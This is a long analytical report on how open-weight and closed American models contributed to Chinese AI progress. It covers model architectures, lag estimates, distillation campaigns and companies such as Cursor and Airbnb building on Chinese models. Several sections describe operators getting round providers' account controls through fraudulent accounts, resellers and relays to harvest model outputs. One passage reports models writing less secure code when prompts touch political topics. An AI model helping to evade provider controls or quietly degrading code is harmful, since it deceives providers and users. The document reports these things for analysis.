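where eᵢ is a list of numbers that the model learns for that expert. The router picks the eight experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those that scored higher. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, while Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion. DeepSeek and Meta trained these models on similar amounts of text, so this explains most of the roughly elevenfold difference in their GPU hours.

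A router can learn to favour a few experts, which leaves the rest poorly trained and the chips that hold them idle. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but too strong a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a number to each expert's score when the router chooses, lowering that number for overloaded experts and raising it for neglected ones. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* compares the two methods on a model with 229 billion parameters. With DeepSeek's method, the model scored higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (74.5 against 70.7), but lower on MMLU (67.2 against 68.3).

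The second change reduced the memory that a model needs for long texts. For every token it has read, a language model stores lists of numbers called keys and values, which the attention mechanism uses to refer back to earlier text. Yi-34B is a good comparison because it has Llama-style attention, the same width as V3 and almost the same number of layers. Its 56 attention heads share eight sets of keys and values, with 128 numbers per list, so it stores 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers for each token in each layer.

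V3 stores a compressed version instead. It multiplies the token's representation h by a matrix W_D to get c = W_D h, a list of 512 numbers, and reconstructs the keys and values from c with two more matrices when it needs them. It also stores 64 numbers that encode the token's position, making 576 in total. At two bytes per number, a text of 128,000 tokens takes about 9 gigabytes, compared with 31 for Yi's method. *LIMINAL* (2025) explains that DeepSeek can merge the reconstruction matrices with neighbouring ones, which reduces the extra computation.

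The compression does not seem to hurt quality much. DeepSeek describes the results as comparable to those of standard attention, and *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of the company's methods, reports no loss of accuracy. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* attributes to the compression the fact that V2 produces text 5.76 times as fast as DeepSeek's first large model. But V2 was also faster because it used only 21 billion parameters per token, while the earlier model used all 67 billion.

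DeepSeek trained V3 from random weights. In DeepSeek's own tests, the base model beat Llama 3.1 405B by 61.6 to 49.0 on a set of competition mathematics problems and by 90.1 to 72.5 on C-Eval. Llama scored slightly higher on a few tests of reading and factual knowledge. So by the end of 2024, DeepSeek would have gained little from starting with Meta's largest model, which was also much more expensive to run.

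Meta itself adopted a mixture of experts in Llama 4, released in April 2025. It did not necessarily take the idea from DeepSeek, since Google researchers had published the method in 2017. Alibaba stayed closer to the old design. Türkoğlu found that the attention code in the standard Qwen3 models, from 2025, differs from Llama's by two added lines and two changed ones, apart from an optional feature that is off by default. The comparison did not cover the Qwen3 models that use a mixture of experts.

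### What published research contributed

Meta invented very little of the design that Chinese laboratories copied. As EleutherAI points out, Google researchers published SwiGLU in 2020 and grouped-query attention, a more efficient form of attention, in 2023. Rotary position encoding, which Alibaba followed Llama in using, came from a Chinese company, Zhuiyi Technology, in 2021.

EleutherAI concludes that 01.AI could have found every innovation it got from Llama 2 elsewhere. This is true of the individual parts, but Meta's choice of which parts to combine was also valuable. Türkoğlu cites an earlier study that tested many proposed changes to the Transformer in one shared codebase and found that most did not help. A laboratory working only from the literature in early 2023 would have had to sort the useful ideas from the rest. Llama provided a combination that evidently worked at scale, along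 with many of the settings needed to train it.

But Meta could have provided this in a paper without releasing any weights. OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3 in 2020 without releasing the model's weights, and DeepSeek used several of the training settings from that paper for V3 four years later. 01.AI took its method for handling long texts from a Meta paper on a version of Llama 2 whose weights Meta never released.

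Released weights did help indirectly, by giving outside researchers models to experiment on. In 2023 a developer known as bloc97 posted a method online for making Llama handle longer texts, and Alibaba used it in the first Qwen models. Bloc97 and others then developed the idea into YaRN, which they tested on Llama 2. DeepSeek later used YaRN to extend V3's context window from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000. Alibaba and DeepSeek therefore benefited from the release of Llama's weights, even though their own models contain none of them.

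Meta's papers and weights did not supply the most laborious parts of the work. Meta disclosed almost nothing about the sources of Llama 2's training data and did not release its training software. 01.AI had to build its own system for collecting and cleaning text, and in its report it attributes Yi's performance mainly to the quality of the resulting data.

### How far behind Chinese models are

In January 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap was four months at its narrowest. It was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, fourteen months after OpenAI released it.

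More recent estimates vary. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry) found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 matched the performance of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier on cybersecurity tasks. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best proprietary models on a general index, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind.

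These figures measure different things, so they don't show that the gap halved between October and December. Epoch AI's seven months is the average gap between China and the United States over three years, while Raschka's figure is the gap between open and closed models on a single day. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists average gaps between open and closed models of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The May figure covers only the months since January 2026, so it leaves out the fourteen-month gap of 2024, which raised the seven-month average.

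How far Chinese models lag also depends on the task, and the gap is not always widest in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, and found it about four months behind on narrow cyber tasks but seven months behind on longer exercises. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found the same model's general abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber abilities similar to those of a model released only four months earlier.

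Public benchmarks may overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?* puts them four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. Questions from public benchmarks can leak into training data, and developers can also train models specifically for that kind of test.

Analysts can calculate different lags from the same scores. Companies release models at irregular intervals, so a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. Suppose the best American model scores 100 in January, its successor scores 110 in July, and a Chinese model scores 104 in August. The lag is seven months if measured from the January model, which is too long because the Chinese model is better, and one month if measured from the July model, which is too short. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 104 in mid-March,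 which gives a lag of about four and a half months. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit smooth lines of this kind. Epoch AI counts from the release that overtook the Chinese score, so its lag in this example is one month in August and grows every day until a better Chinese model appears.

A gap in points doesn't show how many months behind a model is, either. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index when Moonshot launched it in October. Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 and GPT-6 Astra 53. How much time the three-point gap between Kimi and Claude represents depends on how quickly the leading companies are improving. All these estimates also leave out the stronger models that American laboratories have built but not released.

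### Why a smaller gap doesn't reveal its cause

Chinese laboratories could have caught up through better designs, more computing, cleaner data, foreign open models or training on the outputs of closed American ones, and the scores would be the same in each case. The timing is some evidence against Llama's weights being the main cause, since the gap was widest in May 2024 and narrowed after DeepSeek had stopped using Llama's design. But engineers who learned to build models by working with Llama in 2023 could still have been using that experience years later.

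The companies' own explanations are hard to check. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Moonshot's own three-trillion-parameter Kimi K3. Moonshot credits K3's performance to original work on its architecture, according to the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026). That may well be right, but model developers seldom publish the experiments that would prove it. Türkoğlu examined 73 claims of novelty in 40 reports on open-weight models and found that only 19 came with a controlled test of the new feature.

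The commentary also argues that K3.1 Pro disproves the theory that Chinese models depend on distillation, because Moonshot improved it after American companies strengthened their defences. But a developer could still train on answers it had collected earlier, so the improvement does not rule out distillation.

Amazon could download every open model that Moonshot could, and it had easier access to advanced chips, yet its Ergo model was almost twice as far behind the frontier as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Open releases may help explain why both companies were only months behind, but they can't explain why Moonshot was ahead of Amazon.

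## How much came from closed American models instead?

Chinese developers have also distilled closed American models by training their own models on answers from services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. If rivals learned mainly this way, stopping open-weight releases would have prevented less of their gain. We know much more about whether distillation happened than about how much it helped, and the evidence of large-scale use is stronger for commercial laboratories than for the military.

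### What military researchers took from GPT-3.5 and Claude

In *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, published on 31 July 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, many from military institutions, and reported that researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train domestic systems (Baptista, 2026). Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, who wrote the main English account of ChatBIT, had analysed over 60 of the papers. Reuters checked the literature and added about two dozen cases.

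The clearest case comes from PLA Unit 96941, an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing. According to a Reuters story carried by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline, the unit's researchers wanted a language model to work with sensitive military source code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They had GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries so that it could run entirely inside military networks. This arrangement makes sense only if the code they sent to OpenAI was harmless and the secret code went to the domestic model alone, but Reuters's wording doesn't make clear whether this was so.

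GPT-3.5 powered the first version of ChatGPT in 2022, and the unit's paper appeared in 2025. The closed model may have saved the researchers real effort if they started in 2023, but by the time they published, they could easily have had a Chinese open-weight model write the summaries on their own servers.

In another case, researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a text classifier. The classifier was meant to monitor social media and moderate content. Anthropic says it does not offer commercial access to Claude in China. But Haiku was the smallest Claude 3 model, and many other models could have written sample posts for a classifier.

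Cheung argues that military scientists are systematically capturing Western models' reasoning steps, which are harder to teach than correct answers. Neither of these cases is a good example, because code summaries and sample posts are finished answers, and neither GPT-3.5 nor Claude 3 Haiku was built to reason at length. The other papers Cheung read may support the claim better.

The word "distillation" also covers a much older practice that needs no American model. In 2024 researchers at the National University of Defense Technology used it to shrink an image-processing model so that drones could analyse live video even when communications were cut. Researchers at the Academy of Military Science used it to fit a target-recognition model onto tactical hardware in simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. Typically, a small model is trained to match the outputs of a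 large one the team already has. If the large model assigns an image a 70% chance of being a truck, 25% a tank and 5% a bus, the small model is trained to reproduce all three numbers, including the 25% that reflects the truck's resemblance to a tank.

These drone papers are more obviously military than the work with GPT-3.5 and Haiku, but Reuters's description does not connect them to OpenAI or Anthropic. Reuters does not say how many of the 80-odd documents involve a closed American model, so the total can't be treated as a count of extraction from such models.

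PLA researchers have begun to worry about their own models being copied. In January 2026, a team at the Army Engineering University published a paper on reverse-engineering a model's abilities without access to its parameters, and proposed ways to mask the information that a model's public answers reveal.

### The accusations against Chinese laboratories

OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation in early 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The White House made the same charge in an April memo. On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI gave much more detail in a joint advisory on "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" (2026).

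The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad). They said the six had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of how the companies develop AI. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that this is a weaker charge than saying Beijing directed them.

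According to the agencies, the companies reached American models through cloud providers, resellers that strip out details about the user, and grey-market relays known as "transfer stations". Teams of developers shared premium subscriptions to save money. If an American company blocked one route, software switched the requests to another. The companies also tested the quality of the answers in case the American companies had started deliberately degrading them.

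The agencies allege that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but some of those models came out too late. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 or GPT-5 came out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not released until September 2025, after the alleged distillation period. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, since DeepSeek updated both under the same names during 2025. If so, most of the list has no bearing on the original R1, which DeepSeek says it trained without copying reasoning from OpenAI's models.

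The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure does exclude a great deal, but the data was probably a small part of what it excludes. The samples DeepSeek used for its small reasoning models came to about 4.3 billion tokens. Even at $60 per million tokens, a high price for model output, they would cost about $258,000. Distillation would mainly have saved DeepSeek the far larger cost of developing a model that could write the answers.

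The agencies say Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and used GPT-4o for the earlier K2. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* counts 18 American models on Moonshot's list. Two entries, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, are the same Google model. Another, GPT-oss-20b, is an open-weight OpenAI model, which Moonshot could have downloaded and run without fake accounts or permission.

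Moonshot denied in July that it had built K3 through distillation and credited its own innovations. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's questions about the advisory. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, Chen and Li (2026) report that China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. Chen and Li add that the agencies provided no evidence.

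The ministry is right that distillation is common, and the agencies concede that it is legitimate. The agencies object to access through disguised accounts and in breach of the provider's terms, which the ministry did not address in its reply. American and Chinese officials had already discussed the issue in Chengdu in July. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), another Reuters investigation, the Chinese side said it was open to action against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitment.

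In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China went further, finding that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committees drew on the September advisory, so their finding adds less to the case than it seems to, but they also received classified briefings, which may contain stronger evidence.

### How much of China's progress does extraction explain?

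The people best placed to know disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since the official's account supports the case for tighter controls and the other account protects the developers' reputation.

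The most detailed public numbers come from Anthropic. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, collected them in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude to operators affiliated with Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. By these counts, DeepSeek's total was about half of one percent of Alibaba's, so the companies shouldn't be treated as one case. Nobody outside Anthropic has verified the counts.

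These numbers are large for fine-tuning but small for pretraining. If each of the 44.8 million exchanges in the think tank's total were as long as the average sample in DeepSeek's distillation set, 5,355 tokens, they would come to about 240 billion tokens, or 1.6% of the text on which DeepSeek pretrained V3. So the answers could have taught a model to write code, use tools and reason, but each company still needed a strong base model from somewhere else. The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "core" of the companies' strategy. This evidence shows that the companies valued the answers highly, but not what share of a finished model's ability came from them.

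In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026), Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, also argued to Congress that independent innovation would be very unlikely to keep Chinese models so consistently a few months behind American ones. But Epoch AI estimates that the lag has varied between four and fourteen months. A laboratory that reads published research, or has fewer chips than its rivals, could also stay a few months behind without copying anyone's outputs. Mahmood acknowledges that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up development.

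Mahmood also cites V3's tendency to identify itself as ChatGPT. This is weak evidence of a deliberate campaign, because DeepSeek says its web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

The timing does not fit the official's explanation well. In approximate scores that the Special Competitive Studies Project read off Epoch AI's general index of model capability, the American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", so most of the narrowing came before the activity they describe, and the gap widened during a year in which the campaigns reportedly spread to more companies. Smaller-scale distillation from GPT-4 could have helped narrow the gap earlier, and the gap might have widened further without the later campaigns. Still, if extraction were the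 main cause of the narrowing, the gap should have shrunk most when extraction was greatest.

Chips are a competing explanation. *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (House Select Committee on China, April 2026) listed large lawful purchases of advanced chips and sophisticated smuggling networks alongside extraction. If a laboratory obtained more chips and more answers from American models in the same year, both would improve its models, and benchmark scores would not show how much each had contributed.

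Extraction probably sped up progress at the leading Chinese laboratories, especially in programming and tool use, which the agencies repeatedly list as targets. Companies would be unlikely to have maintained thousands of disguised accounts for data that made no difference. But the public evidence does not show that extraction was the main reason the laboratories caught up.

### Can a closed service be cut off?

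Anthropic could count suspicious exchanges and close accounts, whereas Meta could not see what the ChatBIT team was doing with Llama. Closed services have the advantage of this control, but Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that the advantage is smaller than it seems.

In February, Anthropic disclosed over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It later reported that Alibaba-affiliated operators made another 28.8 million through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The later campaign averaged roughly 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily match. An individual account may not look unusual, so Anthropic has to find the connections between accounts. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

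Anthropic already refused to sell to China, and it switched Fable 5 off worldwide in June because of the export-licence order. Yet the agencies say that Moonshot obtained a significant amount of Fable 5 data. The bans did not stop collection, but they may have reduced it a good deal, since nobody knows how much the companies would have collected with open access.

The agencies recommend that American companies look for odd patterns of use, share what they find and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altering answers could work well, because spoiled training data is worse than none. But as The Next Web points out, it would also give some innocent customers bad answers without telling them.

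Anthropic can refuse further requests, but it cannot recall the 28.8 million answers it has already given, just as Meta cannot recall Llama. The answers are still less useful than weights, because they cover only what the rival asked, while the weights contain everything the model learned. The rival also needs new answers whenever the American company releases a better model. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University warned in November 2024 that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. A company can exploit that dependence only if it keeps its next model closed and gets better at detecting customers who hide their identities.

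### Closed teachers and open students

The Shanghai researchers gave their warning in a paper about doing this themselves. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, a closed American reasoning model, translated them with GPT-4o mini and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They then trained Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on these examples.

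Reuters found the same combination elsewhere. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write, score and refine training material in languages other than Chinese, then training smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan reported that they had used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, then trained a smaller model to organise such teams. GPT-4o was by then almost two years old. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method was attractive because a team can keep a good answer from an expensive query and train on it as often as it likes.

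This makes it impossible to divide the credit neatly between open and closed models. For example, Vicuna, the LLaMA derivative that the ChatBIT team used for comparison, would have scored 181 points lower in its developers' test if it had not been fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations. But the developers would have had no model to fine-tune without LLaMA until they found another base. If we measure each contribution by what would be lost without it, the two add up to more than the whole.

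It also matters whose open model is the student. When Vicuna appeared in 2023, the obvious base model was American, so closing Llama would have been a real obstacle. The later projects that trained Qwen models needed nothing from Meta at that stage, although Qwen's early design had drawn on Llama's. If the United States had banned open releases in 2024, these projects would still have had both their closed teacher models and their Chinese student models.

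Developers can now also use open models as teachers instead of closed ones. DeepSeek has allowed them to train on R1's answers since January 2025. An open teacher is probably good enough for a task like summarising code. A laboratory trying to match the newest American model still has a reason to query that model, because open teachers may not yet have the ability it wants.

Chinese companies often publish the models they have trained this way. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said there was "nothing open about supposedly open models" derived from extraction, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. His complaint is fair as to how a company got its data, but anyone can still download the weights. If the agencies are right about Kimi K3, the PLA could gain some of what Moonshot learned from Fable 5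 without an Anthropic account. The Special Competitive Studies Project describes this route, from American service to Chinese open model to state system, as a general mechanism, and says it has not traced the whole route for every model.

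## Who else has built on a rival's or another country's open models?

American companies also build on Chinese models, and the public knows more about their work than about almost any Chinese military project. The best-documented case is Cursor, an AI programming tool whose developer, Anysphere, built its flagship model on Moonshot's Kimi. Companies and state-backed laboratories in Russia, the Gulf and other parts of Asia have also built on Chinese or American weights. Military examples outside China and the United States are much harder to find.

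### How Cursor turned Kimi into Composer 2

Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, released Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 without naming the model underneath. Within hours, an independent developer looking at Cursor's network traffic found an internal label pointing to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Moonshot had released in January, according to a letter the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) sent the company in April. Anysphere co-founder Aman Sanger then admitted that it was "a miss" not to mention Kimi. Moonshot did not object, and said in a statement quoted by Dataconomy that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership.

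The Cursor Research Team says in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) that it built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. The team first continued the pretraining on a large body of text that was mostly code. It did most of this on passages of 32,000 tokens, then extended the length to 256,000 and finished with a short round of fine-tuning on coding tasks.

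The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning. The model attempted programming jobs in copies of Cursor's own working environment, with the same tools that customers' sessions use. The team rewarded correct and concise code and penalised bad habits as they appeared, such as writing a to-do list and leaving the items unfinished.

The method is a variant of the one DeepSeek used for R1. When calculating an answer's advantage, DeepSeek divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group of answers, and Cursor's team does not. Suppose 16 attempts are all correct, but one earns 0.99 instead of 1 because its style is slightly clumsy. The standard deviation is then only about 0.0024, so dividing by it gives the clumsy attempt an advantage of −3.87, compared with −0.58 for a wrong answer in the earlier example of R1's training. Without the division, the clumsy attempt gets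 about −0.009, which is more in proportion to the fault.

Cursor's team used other Chinese releases as well. It moved data between chips with DeepEP, a software library that DeepSeek had published. It also tested its training method on a smaller Qwen model, giving three copies different amounts of extra pretraining and then the same reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting the company's code also earned higher rewards. A developer can therefore save money by running experiments on an open model, even if none of its weights end up in the product.

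### How much work the base replaced

The scores below compare Kimi with the finished model. CursorBench uses tasks from Anysphere's engineers, SWE-bench Multilingual uses real bugs in several programming languages, and Terminal-Bench uses command-line tasks.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, Cursor's run | Kimi K2.5, developer's figure | Composer 2 | GPT-5.4, Cursor's run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | none | 61.3 | 63.9 |
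| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 | 76.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 | 66.5 |

Anysphere's training added between less than one point and 25 points, depending on the test and on whose figure for Kimi we use. CursorBench favours Composer 2 most, because Composer 2 had been trained with Cursor's tools and Kimi had not. The gain of 11–14 points on Terminal-Bench is better evidence of a real improvement. Unmodified Kimi also scored slightly below Anysphere's first Composer model on CursorBench (36.0 against 38.0), so Anysphere would have gained little by putting Kimi into its product without training it further.

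Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from its Kimi base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). By that estimate, Anysphere used three times as much computing as had gone into Kimi, and pretraining an equally good base itself would have increased its computing by a third. The Decoder reports that the company's additional training accounted for 85% of the computing behind the later Composer 2.5. If that model started from the same base, Anysphere used almost six times as much computing as had gone into Kimi.

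This project is very different from ChatBIT, whose developers added a small set of dialogues to a finished model. But Robinson's fraction probably understates what Anysphere got from Moonshot. He had a reason to stress Anysphere's contribution, because he was answering critics who thought the company had passed off someone else's model as its own. His figure also leaves out the data, experienced engineers and trial runs that pretraining would have required. And Anysphere needed a capable base model before it could start reinforcement learning.

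The main saving may therefore have been time, since Kimi let Anysphere sell a model close to the frontier months before it had the means to pretrain its own. Robinson said in March that Cursor would do full pretraining in the future. By June it was training a successor from scratch with Elon Musk's SpaceX, using more than 100,000 GPUs for a model of over 1.5 trillion parameters, according to Huxiu's *Cursor发布1.5T参数新模型并推出Origin平台，SpaceX以600亿美元股票完成收购* (2026). SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August, and Cursor (2026) said the deal gave it access to the world's largest fleet of GPUs.

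Anysphere could probably have built a similar product on DeepSeek's model if Moonshot had kept Kimi closed. Its team compared three candidate base models, Kimi K2.5, Zhipu's GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, on three tests. Kimi scored highest on programming knowledge, answering 83.2% of questions correctly, against 79.2% for GLM-5 and 68.9% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek did best at keeping track of edits to a file and at predicting the company's private code. The team chose Kimi for its generally strong results and partly because it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems.

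All three candidates were Chinese, though, so losing Chinese open models as a group would have hurt much more. In the latest independent ranking that the House committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

### Airbnb, DoorDash and the cost of switching

Airbnb uses Chinese models for more routine work. It runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, according to *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026). One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* reports that chief executive Brian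 Chesky called Qwen "fast and cheap". At these volumes, even small differences in price per job add up, and summarising a support case doesn't require the most capable model.

DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the committees that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. It had made "non-trivial" use of 25 Chinese model families, which it defined as spending at least $5,000 on computing for each. At that minimum, 25 families would cost only $125,000 in total, so DoorDash seems to have been experimenting widely more than relying heavily on these models. Quartz (2026) adds that DoorDash gave lower-level AI work to Kimi K2.6. Its research lab said that both Kimi and Anthropic's Fable 5 had beaten the Anthropic models it used before, at lower cost. An American closed model was therefore a workable alternative for at least some of this work.

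DoorDash also gave the committees a rare estimate of how long it would take to replace a Chinese model. Replacing one built into a larger system could take up to six months, while the company could switch most other uses to another model almost at once. The six-month estimate assumes that engineers have already designed a system around the model. If the model had never existed, they would have designed the system around another one, and the delay might have been much shorter.

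The committees' chairmen compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress eventually spent $5 billion helping carriers remove. DoorDash's answer suggests the comparison is strained, although DoorDash had an obvious reason to play down its dependence. The committees' point about tracing is stronger. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that a company can download, adapt and rename a model, then put it into other products without disclosing its origin. Anysphere's customers learned about Kimi only because a developer went looking. Cursor has more than a million daily users and customers in over half of the Fortune 500, so a lot of American code may have passed through a model with a Chinese base before anyone outside the company knew.

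Airbnb's models run on American servers, so customers' messages don't have to go to Alibaba. Any remaining danger is in the models' weights. The committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. That would matter more in a programming tool than in a customer service assistant. Bot Mutiny read roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages and found no allegation in them that any of the three companies had broken the law.

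Anysphere has told the committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". It described its own replacement for the Kimi base five months ago but has not announced a decision or timetable.

Nobody has a good count of how many other American companies do the same. The committees report that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads on the leading repository, but one engineer can download a model many times, and many downloads never lead to a product. In their April letter, the committees also write that Chinese models went from about 1% of global AI workloads in late 2024 to about 30% a year later. They cite a Medium blog post for both workload figures, so those figures deserve little weight.

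### Beijing's side of the dilemma

China's government also has to decide whether to let a rival use its companies' best work. In a July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping listed openness first and security second among four views on how AI should develop internationally. Some observers heard a firm commitment to open-weight models, but Webster disagrees, pointing out that Xi's phrase "open source and openness" goes back to a 2017 government plan that predates large language models. Xi also ended the speech by calling for better measures against loss of control. China's main regulation on generative AI commits the state to giving development and security equal weight.

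The releases Beijing has allowed are better evidence than the speech. The government could stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, so Webster infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Officials also have reasons to like open releases, which attract investors and staff to Chinese start-ups and put Chinese technology into other countries' products. Export controls add another reason, because a company without enough chips to both serve its users and train its next model can publish its current model's weights and let others run it on their own hardware.

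The House committees see a more deliberate plan to make other countries dependent. They cite a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and they cite researchers at a state academy who wrote about combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". New licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. These explanations are compatible, since Moonshot can publish Kimi to win customers while officials approve because they want influence.

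Researchers disagree about what might change Beijing's mind. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will, because the authorities watch the domestic internet closely and the strongest models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger. Mark Witzke, who studies technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) of the *South China Morning Post* that China might decide, as the United States had, that such models were too dangerous to release, "especially in open form".

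Both commented before September, when an American developer judged Zhipu's newest open model to be about as good at building cyber exploits as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Witzke had named Mythos as the kind of model that might prompt a change. Zhipu still published the model's weights, and Moonshot followed with K3.1 Pro in October. If Beijing has a threshold for acting, it does not seem to be Mythos Preview's level in cybersecurity, though Beijing may just be slow to react.

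The House committees say that Beijing has "reportedly considered" restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. That would be hard to do while still publishing the weights, because anyone with a copy can share it. In practice, Beijing would have to keep the strongest models closed and let companies offer them only to approved customers. American companies could keep the models they already have, so Airbnb's assistant would still work, but Anysphere could not build on the next Kimi. The PLA, which now uses the same open models, could still run closed ones on its own networks if their developers cooperated.

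### National models in Russia, the Gulf and Asia

Russian companies have been fairly open about starting from Chinese weights. T-Bank, a large online bank, built its first T-Pro model on Qwen2.5 and T-Pro 2.0 on Qwen3-32B. It adapted the vocabulary so that Russian text takes fewer tokens, then trained further on Russian material. Yandex, the country's main search company, said in February 2025 that it had started YandexGPT 5 Pro from Qwen2.5-32B's weights, although it trained the smaller Lite version from scratch. Sberbank says it trained GigaChat 3 Ultra from scratch, but with an architecture close to DeepSeek-V3's.

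These are commercial models, and their use of Qwen is not evidence about the Russian army. An open base is probably more useful to a Russian company than to an American one. DoorDash can switch to Anthropic, but Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their services in Russia, and sanctions make the chips for pretraining harder to buy. Llama would have been the obvious substitute for Qwen, and Meta cannot prevent a Russian bank from using a copy, just as it could not stop the ChatBIT team.

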